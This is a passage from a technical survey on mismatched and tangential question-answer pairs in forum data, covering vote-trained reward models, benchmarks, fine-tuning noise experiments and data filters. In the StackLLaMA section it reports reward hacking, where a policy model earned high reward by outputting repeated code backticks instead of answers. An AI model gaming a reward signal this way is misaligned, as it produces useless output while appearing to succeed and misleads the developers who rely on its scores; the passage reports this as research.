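Model size explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it. WorldPM's smallest model has about seven times as many parameters as the one Rosset and colleagues trained, but when they tested StackLLaMA's 7-billion-parameter reward model, it did worse than their small model. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their full mixture, including the hard negatives. It scored 74.9 on the Stack Exchange ranking, compared with 64.6 for the small model on the same mixture. The increase in size added about 10 points, while hard negatives had added 33.

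The amount of training data probably also matters. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy separately on held-out pairs where voters preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer won, but only 57% of those where the shorter one did. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and kept rising on the second. A model whose training stops early has mostly learned to favor longer answers, and it needs many more examples to learn what makes a short answer better than a long one.

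The 905,000 questions that Rosset and colleagues used have about 3.4 answers each, enough for a few million pairs. Fifteen million pairs is only about two doublings more, which usually brings a modest improvement under a power law.

The form of the test could explain much of the difference between the results. Wang and colleagues had their models choose between two answers, while Rosset and colleagues had theirs find one answer among 44. A reward model that scored the best answer above 36 of the 40 hard negatives on every question would be right in 90% of two-way comparisons with these negatives. But the best answer would never rank higher than fifth, so the mean reciprocal rank would be at most 20, which is lower than the vote-only model's 31.2.

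A much weaker model could also get the same ranking score. If a model put the best answer first on a quarter of the questions and ranked the answers at random on the rest, it would score about 32 but be right in only 63% of two-way comparisons. Rosset and colleagues don't report two-way accuracy on the hard negatives, so their result doesn't show how good the vote-only model was by the standard Wang and colleagues used.

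The two tests also differ in who wrote the off-topic answers. In the ranking test, people wrote both the right answers and the hard negatives, on the same site and often on the same subject. In OffsetBias, GPT-4 wrote all the off-topic answers and none of the right ones, so a reward model that gave GPT-4's style low scores would do well without using the instruction. Vote-trained models may do this, since the one that Rosset and colleagues trained gave GPT-4's answers low scores even when people preferred them. WorldPM's growing preference for shorter answers could also improve its OffsetBias results without any use of the instruction.

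The results are compatible because a reward model trained on votes can learn to reject many polished but off-topic answers, yet may still do poorly when the off-topic answer is a popular post from the same forum. Running WorldPM on the 44-answer ranking test would test this, but nobody seems to have published that result. The ranking test is more relevant to a developer worried about tangential forum answers, because its wrong answers look like the ones in the data.

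### Scores on a newer test

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has a part called Focus that deals only with this problem. It starts from 495 requests, most of them from real chatbot users. A language model slightly changed each request, and responses to the changed versions became the off-topic answers. For each original request, a reward model scores one normal answer and three off-topic ones, and it succeeds if the normal answer gets the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

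The scores from 2025 were already high:

| Model | Type | Focus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 98.4% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | General language model as judge | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General language model as judge | 80.5% |

A model with only 8 billion parameters scored best, beating much more capable general models. Training data seems to be part of the reason. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, a mixture of preference data from the Skywork project helped particularly with Focus. QRM-Gemma-2-27B also did well, although it comes from the same line of models as QRM-Llama3-8B, whose score gaps barely changed when researchers swapped the question.

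*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses Focus to evaluate language models as judges, and sets aside 100 Focus cases for improving the judges' instructions. But the top reward model scores 98.4% on Focus, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart. Malik and colleagues manually checked their method of making off-topic answers, but not every answer it produced, so a few of the remaining errors could be mistakes in the test.

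None of these scores isolates what a model learns from votes, and all the wrong answers in Focus come from altered requests. The labelled comments from Qatar Living would allow a different test, because the bad ones are actual replies that people posted under questions they fail to answer. A reward model could score pairs of good and bad comments from the same thread, and the labels would show how often it scored the bad one higher.

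## What fine-tuning on mismatched pairs does to a model's answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every answer in the training data, including those that don't address their questions. A language model trained on mismatched pairs may therefore start to write off-topic answers, whereas a reward model that misjudges an off-topic answer only gives it the wrong score. Whether users notice depends on how many mismatched pairs there are, how similar the off-topic answers are to one another, and how the software picks an answer from the model's probabilities.

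### What the loss rewards

Suppose a faulty script gives a share *e* of the questions an answer from a random thread. Write p(a | q) for the probability that a proper answer to question *q* is *a*, and s(a) for the probability that an answer drawn from the whole dataset is *a*. In training, answer *a* then follows question *q* with probability

t(a | q) = (1 − e) × p(a | q) + e × s(a)

If the model gives this answer the probability m(a | q), its average loss on the question is

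average loss = −Σ t(a | q) × log m(a | q)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This loss equals a fixed amount that depends only on *t*, plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between *t* and *m*. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when *m* equals *t*, so the ideal model reproduces the faults in the data in exact proportion.

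If *e* is 0.1, a model that samples answers at random according to their probabilities gives a stray answer about one time in ten. That answer will usually be stray from beginning to end. Suppose 1% of all answers in the dataset begin with "In Python", but only one in 100,000 proper answers about cast-iron pans does. Once the model has written those words under a question about pans, the odds that it is producing a stray answer are 0.1 × 0.01 to 0.9 × 0.00001, or about 111 to 1. The model then assigns nearly all the probability to continuations about programming.

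Choosing the most likely answer usually hides the effect of the mismatched pairs. If 30% of proper answers recommend drying and oiling the pan, that advice has a probability of at least 27%. The stray answers share 10% among thousands of unrelated texts, so each is far less likely. In practice, software that avoids sampling picks the most likely next token at each step, which is called greedy decoding. This can still start a stray answer. If proper answers open in 20 equally common ways, each opening has a probability of 4.5%, but a word that opens half of the stray answers has a probability of 5%, so greedy decoding picks that word.

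Real fine-tuning doesn't reach this ideal, because it starts from a model that has already learned a great deal about questions and answers, and it stops after a few passes through the data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (Li and Sen, 2026) cites earlier work which found that neural networks learn clean patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. Long training would therefore tend towards one stray answer in ten, and a short run may produce fewer.

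### Why tangential answers do more harm

Random stray answers are harmless under greedy decoding mainly because they have so little in common, but many tangential answers to a question may say the same thing. Suppose 10% of the answers to a question about preventing rust are mismatched, and all of these recommend steel wool. The proper answers recommend 20 different methods equally often, so each method has a probability of 4.5%. Steel wool is then the most likely answer. A model that samples would recommend it one time in ten, while one that always takes the most likely answer would recommend it every time.

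In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with questions about fictional entities, which a model can't have learned about before. They mixed wrong answers into the training data in varying proportions, either concentrated on a few alternatives or scattered. Accuracy fell faster when the wrong answers were concentrated, and the model made more confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which it gave a higher probability than the average for its correct answers.

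Some confident errors appeared even when the researchers had added no wrong answers. For each of these errors, an average of 27 training examples paired a similar question with the same answer, which was presumably right for those questions. After the researchers removed examples whose questions closely resembled the ones the model had got wrong, the error rate fell from 6.8% to 3.8%. They chose what to remove by looking at the model's mistakes, so a developer who doesn't know the mistakes in advance should expect a smaller gain. The answers were also short facts, which leave less room for partial relevance than forum posts do. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to give one question's answer to a similar question even when every training pair is correct, and tangential pairs would add to these errors.

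Research on classification also suggests that realistic errors do more harm than random ones. Li and Sen cite a study in which BERT, an older language model, handled randomly assigned wrong labels but did much worse with realistic ones that depended on the text. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a similar result for finding names in text, where real mistakes by people and programs were considerably harder to train on than simulated ones. Experiments that shuffle answers at random may therefore underestimate the harm from the mismatches that occur naturally in forums.

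### Experiments with swapped answers

Li and Sen ran the closest controlled test of mismatched pairs. They used SQuAD, a dataset in which each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, and replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the training answers with random answers to other questions. They tested the models on clean data with greedy decoding. The table shows F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

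| Model | Before fine-tuning | No answers swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

As a rough standard, if Llama 2 had sampled stray answers 20% of the time, matching the mixture, and they had earned nothing, its score would have fallen from 85.7 to about 69. It fell only to 79.0. In eight of the nine cases, the actual score was higher than this calculation gives, so the models did better than a sampler that had learned the mixture perfectly. But scores still fell under greedy decoding, which should have avoided the stray answers if the models had fitted the mixture exactly. This may be because a model unsure of the right answer spreads its probability over several candidates,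 making it easier for a common stray word to come first.

The exception is Llama 2 fine-tuned with 30% of the answers swapped, which scored far below the same model with 40% swapped. More bad data shouldn't help, so this may be one unlucky run. Li and Sen repeated training with other random seeds only for a different task, classifying reviews as positive or negative.

Swapped answers did much less harm in translation. Replacing 40% of the French translations with unrelated sentences lowered Llama 2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, only from 52.0 to 50.4. The harm evidently depends a good deal on the type of task, and forum answers are unlike the answers in either task. They are much longer than SQuAD's, and a question rarely determines their wording as closely as an English sentence determines its French translation. All three models are also old and small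 by current standards.

Damage to the question seems to matter less than damage to the answer. When Li and Sen added typing errors to the passages, Llama 2's F1 score stayed between 83.7 and 86.9. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) shuffled the words in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's training instructions but left the answers unchanged. Models trained with half or more of the words shuffled often did well on ordinary tests, and a model trained on completely shuffled instructions sometimes beat one trained on the originals.

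This is mildly reassuring for forum data with badly written questions. It is less reassuring for pipelines that keep only the title, because they discard the body of the question, whereas a shuffled instruction still contains all the words.

The harm may also vary by subject. *RobustFT* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on faulty answers lowered performance most in knowledge-heavy fields such as history, healthcare and law, though those faults weren't specifically mismatches.

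### LIMA's comparison of Stack Exchange data

In *LIMA*, a Meta project, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, 400 of them from Stack Exchange. To test how much the selection mattered, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Each model wrote five sampled answers to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded their helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered data scored about half a point higher on average.

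Mismatched pairs could account for some of that gap. If unfiltered data made one answer in ten stray, and each stray answer scored 3 points lower than a proper one, the average would fall by 0.3. But the filter removed far more than mismatches. For the filtered data, the researchers

- took high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone;
- kept only the top answer, and only if it had a score of at least 10;
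- dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096;
- dropped answers written in the first person;
- dropped answers that referred to other answers;
- removed links and images from the remaining text.

The first rule prevents mismatches caused by scripts that cut off the body of a question, and the rule about other answers catches some replies to other users. The length and first-person rules mostly change style. A model trained only on answers of at least 1,200 characters will write longer ones, which ChatGPT may have preferred whether or not they were more relevant. The filter also keeps long, popular answers that are off topic. The half-point gap is therefore the combined effect of several changes, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better matching.

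Zhou and colleagues also trained on increasingly large sets of filtered Stack Exchange examples. Helpfulness stayed about the same with 16 times as much data. A developer with plenty of forum answers can therefore discard many doubtful pairs with little loss, at least when the aim is to teach a model how to respond rather than to add knowledge.

They also found that as training continued, the model became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, yet ChatGPT graded the model's answers higher. This complicates the mixture argument. Low loss on forum data is therefore a poor guide to helpfulness, and the best time to stop training may be well after that loss reaches its minimum.

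### Fine-tuning without the questions

Pretrained models may tolerate many faulty pairs because they already know how questions and answers go together. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on an extended LIMA dataset of 1,030 examples with the questions left blank. A language model compared this answer-only model's responses with those of a model trained on the complete pairs. The answer-only model won 43% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Llama 2 7B without fine-tuning won 2.4%. Results were similar with OLMo, whose developers hadn't intentionally included instruction data in its earlier training.

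The researchers also measured how often a model gave the right answer a higher probability than a random answer to another question. Llama 2 did so 80% of the time before any fine-tuning and 77% after ordinary fine-tuning. The original model could already distinguish the two, but it gave both a lower probability than text that didn't answer anything, such as a continuation of the question. Training on answers alone made answers in general more likely, and the model gave relevant ones a higher probability because of what it had already learned. The wrong answers were chosen at random, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model could distinguish a right answer from a tangential one.

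An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested the same idea with four models and three datasets. On average across the datasets, human raters found 84% of answers acceptable for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 90% for a 9-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that models may use Stack Exchange threads, which are common in pretraining text, to learn how answers relate to questions.

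Models trained without the questions did do worse on requests with several parts. On a test that counts how many requirements each answer meets, Llama 3.1 8B met 77% after training on complete pairs and 69% after training on answers alone. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 79% and 74%. One request was for physics questions followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The answer-only model put the keywords first and separated them with commas. A simple check for topic would miss these mistakes because the answer was still relevant.

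An earlier experiment in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) often comes up in this context, but it tested mistakes in the prompt, whereas a mismatched forum pair has the mistake in the answer that the model learns to write. Kung and Peng trained a 770-million-parameter model on prompts that contained a worked example, and in some runs the example showed an input with the wrong output. The answer that the model learned to produce was correct in every run. With up to 50 training examples per task, the wrong worked examples made almost no difference. With 200, the model that had seen correct worked examples did slightly better.

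Training on mismatched questions differs from training with no questions. Leaving the question empty doesn't train the model to ignore what it has already learned about relevance, whereas a mismatched pair trains it to follow a particular question with an answer that doesn't fit. If every pair were mismatched at random, *e* would be 1, and a model that ignored the question completely would have the lowest loss. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model's answers less relevant, even if it isn't needed to teach relevance.

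Fine-tuning on mismatched pairs may worsen only the answers to questions similar to those in the pairs. When Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models only on poems, the models still wrote ordinary biographies and recipes on request, and mostly wrote verse for requests that resembled their training data. Similarly, training on tangential answers about rust might worsen a model's advice about pans without affecting its answers about tax. No one has tested this with mismatched pairs.

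### Training against a reward model built on votes

After supervised fine-tuning, a developer can train a model further by reinforcement learning, using a reward model's scores as the reward. Most recipes subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its earlier version. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result for a given question is

new probability of *a* ∝ old probability of *a* × exp(r(q, a) / β)

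This formula shows how faults from the two training stages combine. Suppose 10% of a fine-tuned model's answers are tangential and the reward model scores relevant answers 0.85 points higher, the gap it would learn if voters chose the mismatched answer in 30% of mixed pairs. The first row below shows how often the model would then give a tangential answer. In the second row, tangential answers also get 2 extra points for length.

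| Reward for tangential answers | Share of answers at β = 1 | Share of answers at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 points lower | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.85 lower for relevance, 2 higher for length | 26% | 53% |

Even a weak preference for relevance reduces the number of irrelevant answers if nothing else differs. But when the reward model scores irrelevant answers higher for some other feature, reinforcement learning makes them more common, and a weaker penalty increases this effect.

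For StackLLaMA, a 2023 demonstration, Hugging Face fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Stack Exchange questions and answers, then trained a reward model on the site's votes. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains that using human ratings directly would be expensive because people would have to rate new answers after every round of training.

*StackLlama*, written by the model's developers, describes sudden jumps in reward during some runs. When the developers looked at the model's answers, they found mostly repetitions of the three backticks that mark a block of code. The reward model had learned that Stack Exchange answers with code usually rank higher than those without it, so the backticks alone earned a high score. They saw this fairly rarely and expected the KL penalty to prevent it in most cases.

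A string of backticks doesn't answer any question, so the exploit shows that a reward learned from votes can favour a feature of the answer over relevance. But it is weak evidence about the effects of mismatched pairs, because code helps in many programming answers, and a reward model could learn to favour backticks from data in which every answer matched its question.

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain*, used Stack Overflow votes to train GPT Neo, a model with 125 million parameters. They kept questions about using Python libraries and excluded posts with code, links or images, which left 6,946 training examples. They built two reward models, one that predicted a score based on an answer's votes and one trained on comparisons between answers.

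Only 1,804 comparisons came from real forum answers, so the researchers added 6,872 answers written by the fine-tuned model and treated them as bad. The reward models reached 93% and 95% accuracy on held-out data. Much of that accuracy probably came from the added answers, since a reward model could do well just by separating human writing from that of a very small language model.

Training against the comparison-based reward failed, and the model began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences. Training against predicted vote scores was stable:

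| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted vote score, average of ten answers | 0.126 | 0.187 |
| Predicted vote score, best of ten | 0.375 | 0.371 |
| ROUGE-1, overlap of single words with the forum answer | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| BERTScore, similarity of meaning to the forum answer | 0.948 | 0.949 |

The average reward rose by about half, while similarity to the real answers hardly changed. The best of ten answers didn't improve either, which suggests that training mostly made the model give its better answers more often. Word overlap with the forum answer is a poor test of usefulness, because a correct answer can use different words. The researchers judged whether answers to 100 questions were useful, but used those judgements to compare the scoring methods and didn't report how often each model's answers were useful. The higher reward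 could therefore reflect more relevant answers, or only a style that the reward model scored highly.

### Relevance, style and directness

Nobody appears to have fine-tuned a model on forum answers with and without the tangential ones, then compared how often it missed the question. The measured losses of relevance come from tests that used random swaps in other kinds of data. It is reasonable to infer from those tests and the mixture argument that tangential pairs make a model's standard of a good answer, its *learned helpfulness*, depend less on what the asker wanted.

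Effects on style are easier to observe and can come from very few examples. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single answers, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45% to 76%. A few bad examples might change a model's style just as easily. Filtering doesn't remove every forum habit. The researchers excluded first-person answers from LIMA's Stack Exchange data, but when asked about a neighbour's barking dog, the model still wrote that it had used a sedating medicine on dogs before. It may have learned the habit in pretraining or from the other training examples.

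A model trained on answers that digress into related facts may learn to digress too, but no study here measured how soon a model answers the question. Directness isn't always an advantage. When Zhou and colleagues wrote answers for LIMA, they often acknowledged the question before answering it, and this consistent format generally improved performance in early experiments.

More worryingly, a model might learn to replace the question, as people on forums do when they answer a better one without saying so. The user would then get fluent, correct advice on a problem they didn't ask about.

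## Filters that use similarity, ranking or likelihood

Developers can try to remove mismatched pairs before training, but they can't check millions of forum answers by hand. Automatic filters score every question-answer pair and drop those on the wrong side of a threshold. Most of these filters come from research on search models, which learn from queries paired with passages that should answer them. The filters are good at finding answers that ended up under the wrong question by accident, but much worse at finding tangential answers, which probably do more harm in training.

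### Similarity and cross-encoder scores

The simplest filter computes the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the question and the answer. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. *WebFAQ* (2025), a collection of question-answer pairs from websites in many languages, used a threshold of 0.5. Its developers accept that their filters also remove genuine pairs.

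This score measures whether two texts are about similar things, not whether one answers the other. The reply "pectinex weak soln few hrs keep checkin" shares no words with a question about taking raspberries apart, while the comment about stains on a dress mentions raspberries. An embedding model could easily give the stain comment the higher score.

A *cross-encoder* processes the question and the answer together and outputs one relevance score. It can therefore detect when a question about preventing rust is paired with an answer about removing it. It needs more compute than an embedding model, which processes each text only once, because it must process every combination of texts separately.

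*Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps a pair only if a small cross-encoder, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, scores it at 0.4 or more. Of about 1.05 million Stack Exchange questions with voted answers, 39% survived the whole pipeline, compared with 80% for Natural Questions, which matches Google queries to Wikipedia passages. The other 61% of the Stack Exchange pairs were not necessarily mismatched, because later steps also drop a pair if they can't find two suitable wrong answers for its question, or if adding machine-written explanations to both texts lowers their similarity by more than 10%.

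Cross-encoders are now fast enough for very large collections. Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseOn with the LateOn*, scored 1.4 billion pairs from 34 public sources and kept 665 million after all their filters. For most sources the threshold was 3.0, on a different scale from the 0.4 above. They chose it to make the result resemble an earlier, unreleased training mixture that its makers had described, and did not base it on a count of mismatches. They also published every pair's score instead of deleting the low-scoring pairs, which seems wise because a developer who needs cleaner data can raise the threshold without scoring the pairs again.

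### Ranking an answer among random passages

A fixed similarity threshold can reject correct answers to vague questions. A title such as "Cast iron help" may get a low similarity score with every answer, including the right one. The rank test avoids this problem by comparing the stored answer with other texts for the same question.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, used this test to build E5, a family of embedding models. They started with 1.3 billion pairs from the web, including Reddit posts with comments and Stack Exchange questions with upvoted answers. The filter had three steps:

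1. Train an embedding model on all the pairs, including the mismatched ones.
2. For each question, use this model to score the stored answer and 1 million random passages.
3. Keep the pair only if the stored answer ranks first or second.

About 270 million pairs, or 21%, passed. The researchers chose the top two places after looking at the quality of the data by hand.

A model can filter the same faulty data it was trained on because neural networks tend to learn clean examples before faulty ones. A model trained on thousands of sound pairs about cooking will have learned that questions about pans go with answers about pans. It won't yet have memorised that one such question was paired with instructions for resetting a router, so it will rank the router answer low.

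A larger pool makes the test stricter. A pair passes if at most one passage in the pool fits the question better than the stored answer does. The number of better passages varies by chance. If a pool of a million random passages contains one on average, the pair passes about 74% of the time. If it contains five on average, the pair passes only 4% of the time. Correct short replies often fail for this reason. "Yes, since 2019" may be exactly what an asker wanted to know, but a pool of a million passages will contain several that look closer to the question.

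Filtering helped E5 more when training data was scarce. On six search tests, Wang and colleagues measured how high the right passages appeared among the first ten results, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 1 million training pairs, the average score was 34.9 without the filter and 40.7 with it. With all the pairs, it was 50.0 without the filter and 51.6 with it, although the unfiltered set was about four times as large. The tests only measured how well E5 finds passages, so they don't show how much the filter would improve a chatbot's answers.

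Later projects kept the test but scored pairs with an existing embedding model. To filter data for Nomic Embed v2, Nussbaum and Duderstadt (*Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models*, 2025) divided each language's data into segments of 1 million pairs. They used a small multilingual E5 model and again kept only pairs whose own document ranked in the top two. They report that Arctic Embed 2.0 used segments of 3 million pairs and accepted the top 20, which is more than three times as lenient relative to segment size.

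The source of the other passages also matters. *MOSAIC* (2025), a method for adapting embedding models to one field, draws up to 1 million pairs from the dataset it is cleaning and ranks each document against the others in that sample. If the dataset is a cooking forum, many of the other passages will be about pans and rust. A tangential answer is then likely to rank lower than it would among random web pages, but a good answer is likely to rank lower too.

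### How much the question helps to predict the answer

The *IFD score* (instruction-following difficulty) uses a language model's predictions instead of similarity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced it to choose training examples for fine-tuning. The model goes through the stored answer twice, once with the question in front of it and once without, and both times the program records the average loss per token:

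IFD = average token loss with the question / average token loss without it

Suppose an answer about oiling a pan has an average token loss of 2.6 on its own, which is a typical probability of about 7% per token. With the question in front, the loss falls to 2.1, or about 12% per token. The score is 2.1 / 2.6, or 0.81, so the question made the answer easier to predict. If the loss with the question is 2.65 instead, the score is 1.02. The question then made the answer slightly harder to predict, so the filter treats the pair as a suspected mismatch.

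Some papers use *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, in place of the loss itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, do this, for example. Perplexity rises whenever loss rises, so a pair above 1 on one version of the score is also above 1 on the other. Away from 1, the two versions can disagree about which pair is harder:

| Loss with the question | Loss without it | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
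|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 2.60 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 2.65 | 2.60 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The pair in the top row has a higher loss ratio than the pair in the bottom row, but a lower perplexity ratio. A threshold of 0.9 or a rule such as "keep the highest tenth" therefore selects different pairs depending on which ratio is used.

The score also depends on the answer's length. The question mostly helps the model predict the opening of an answer, because after a sentence or two the answer has made the topic clear. If the question reduces the total loss by 30 units and the loss without it is 2.6 per token, a 30-token answer scores 0.62 and a 300-token answer scores 0.96. The long answer's score is close to that of a mismatch, even though both answers fit the question equally well.

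The score takes little compute, since even a very small model gives a usable ordering. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues compared GPT-2 with the much larger Llama 2 7B on three datasets. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.68 to 0.80, where 1 means the same order. The scores matched less closely at the extremes. Only 24% to 42% of the examples that one model scored in the hardest 5% were also in the other's hardest 5%. The researchers didn't report how often both models score the same pair above 1, which is what matters for finding mismatches.

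### Choosing the hardest examples brings mismatches back

The original method uses 1 only as an upper limit. Li and colleagues discarded the pairs that scored above 1 and trained on those with the *highest* remaining scores, because a high score is meant to show that the model still has something to learn from the example. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 5% of the Alpaca dataset, chosen this way, did better than one trained on all of it. Human judges preferred its answers on 49 of 100 test requests and the full-data model's on 26, with 25 ties. Models trained on the lowest-scoring examples did worst.

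Keeping only the pairs that score just below 1 is a risky way to choose forum data. The score can't distinguish an answer that is hard to predict because it is subtle from one that is hard to predict because it has little to do with the question, and both end up just below 1. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 pairs are mismatched, and 400 of these score above 1 and another 400 between 0.95 and 1. None of the 9,000 sound pairs scores above 1, and 450 score between 0.95 and 1. Removing everything above 1 lowers the share of mismatched pairs from 10% to about 6%. But if the developer then keeps only the 850 pairs between 0.95 and 1, 47% of the training data is mismatched.

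Alpaca was not a good test of this, because a language model wrote each of its 52,002 answers in response to the instruction stored with it, so few can be mismatched. For forum data, it would be safer to use the score only to remove pairs, and not to rank the rest by difficulty. A developer could set the threshold after reading some pairs with scores between 0.9 and 1.

Researchers still use the score in its original form. In *Quality over Quantity*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used it to select training examples for writing Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They discarded every pair with a score of 1 or more, calling this boundary "parameter-free" because it follows from the definition and needs no tuning. They then grouped the remaining examples into clusters of similar designs and kept the highest-scoring ones from each. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on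 20% to 25% of the data solved 44.1% of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 37.2% when trained on all of it. However, badly mismatched code had little chance of reaching the IFD step because they had already run every program in a simulator and dropped those that failed, which can't be done with forum answers about rust or driving licences.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compared their own selection method with a baseline that selects examples with high IFD scores. Models trained on the highest-scoring tenth of two datasets beat models trained on all the data. On one dataset, a Llama 3.1 model trained on the top tenth won more often than it lost, by a margin of about 20% of the test requests. Selecting for high IFD scores therefore still works well on machine-written data.

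They also measured how much each example helped a model with related requests when the prompt included it as a demonstration. Difficulty did not predict helpfulness well. The top tenth of examples by difficulty and the top tenth by helpfulness overlapped by 10.1% on one dataset and 14.4% on the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Poorly matched pairs near the boundary may be one reason, since an answer that ignores its question makes a bad demonstration, but Han and Huang didn't check for this.

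### The Noisy Pair Corrector

The filters so far score each pair once, before training. The Noisy Pair Corrector, which Zhang and colleagues built for search models, looks for mismatches again at the start of every pass through the data, using the model that it is training. It works as follows:

1. **Warm-up.** Train the model on all pairs in the ordinary way for a few passes, so that it learns roughly which texts belong together.
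2. **Loss against random negatives.** For each pair, calculate how well the model picks out the stored answer from among random answers to other questions.
3. **Gaussian mixture.** Fit two bell curves to these losses, one for the low values and one for the high values. Flag a pair as mismatched unless it has more than a 50% chance of belonging to the low curve.
4. **Soft labels.** Train for one pass. On flagged pairs, ignore the stored label and use the predictions of an averaged copy of the model instead. Then return to step 2.

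The loss in step 2 has the form

loss = −log [e^s / (e^s + e^s₁ + … + e^s_m)]

where *s* is the model's score for the stored answer and s₁ to s_m are its scores for the random ones. With 255 random answers, a stored answer that scores no better than any of them has a loss of ln(256), or about 5.5. If it scores 8 points above each of them, the loss is only 0.08.

The method sets the threshold automatically from the two bell curves. Suppose the low curve has a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 80% of the pairs, while the high curve has a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 1 and the other 20%. A pair with a loss of 1.5 then has a 96% chance of belonging to the low curve, so the method treats it as sound. At a loss of 2 the chance is 40%, so the method flags the pair. In a dataset with different losses, the curves and the threshold would change.

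The averaged model in step 4 is a running average of the trained model's recent versions:

new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × current model

A single bad pair affects the averaged model less than the current one. For every question, the averaged model assigns probabilities to the candidate answers in the batch, and the current model learns to match these soft labels. If the pair seems sound, the current model also learns from the stored label. A flagged question can therefore still be useful if another answer in the batch suits it. Soft labels require several candidate answers, but supervised fine-tuning has only one stored answer per question, so a developer cleaning chatbot data could use the flags but not the soft labels.

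### Results with shuffled pairs and with real noise

Zhang and colleagues tested the corrector on Natural Questions and TriviaQA after shuffling 20% or 50% of the training pairs. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model's first result was correct. All the models also trained on hard negatives. The middle column is for a model trained without the shuffled pairs.

| Test and share of pairs shuffled | Ordinary training | Unshuffled pairs only | Noisy Pair Corrector |
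|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 20% | 37.61 | 51.66 | 51.85 |
| Natural Questions, 50% | 23.87 | 48.87 | 48.81 |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 43.39 | 55.35 | 56.03 |
| TriviaQA, 50% | 28.47 | 53.07 | 53.09 |

When half the pairs on Natural Questions were shuffled to be mismatched, ordinary training did worse than BM25, a much older method that matches keywords and needs no training pairs. The right passage was among the first 20 results 55.1% of the time, against 59.1% for BM25. With the corrector, results were about the same as those from training on the unshuffled pairs alone, and it had little room to improve at finding the mismatched ones.

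Most of the benefit came from detection. With half the pairs shuffled, the right passage was among the first 20 results for 54.6% of the development questions with neither part of the method, 58.6% with soft labels only, 77.6% with detection only and 80.1% with both. A warm-up of one to ten passes gave a top-1 score of about 50%, but after 20 passes the score fell to 38%, presumably because the model had begun to memorise the shuffled pairs and no longer gave them a high loss.

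Results on StaQC, the collection of Stack Overflow questions and code, are more relevant to forum data because its mismatches are real. The gains there were much smaller. The share of questions with the right code among the first three results rose from 31.2% to 34.4% on StaQC, and from 33.4% to 38.0% on SO-DS, a smaller set from highly upvoted Stack Overflow posts about data science.

Several things could explain the difference. StaQC may simply contain fewer mismatched pairs than a dataset with half its answers shuffled. The search is also easier, with 14,600 pieces of code to look through rather than 21 million passages, and the scores aren't comparable. But probably many of StaQC's mismatches are also tangential and the method misses them. Zhang and colleagues describe the detected StaQC pairs they list as "almost irrelevant", which suggests that the corrector finds the most obvious mismatches.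 No one can compare the result with training on the sound pairs alone, because nobody has labelled all of them.

### Why tangential answers pass

Most of these filters accept an answer that matches the subject of a question, even if it doesn't address the request. For example, if someone asks how to keep a cast-iron pan from rusting, an answer from a random thread matches neither the subject nor the request. Advice to scrub the rust off with steel wool would pass most of these filters because it is about rust on cast iron, although it doesn't explain how to prevent it.

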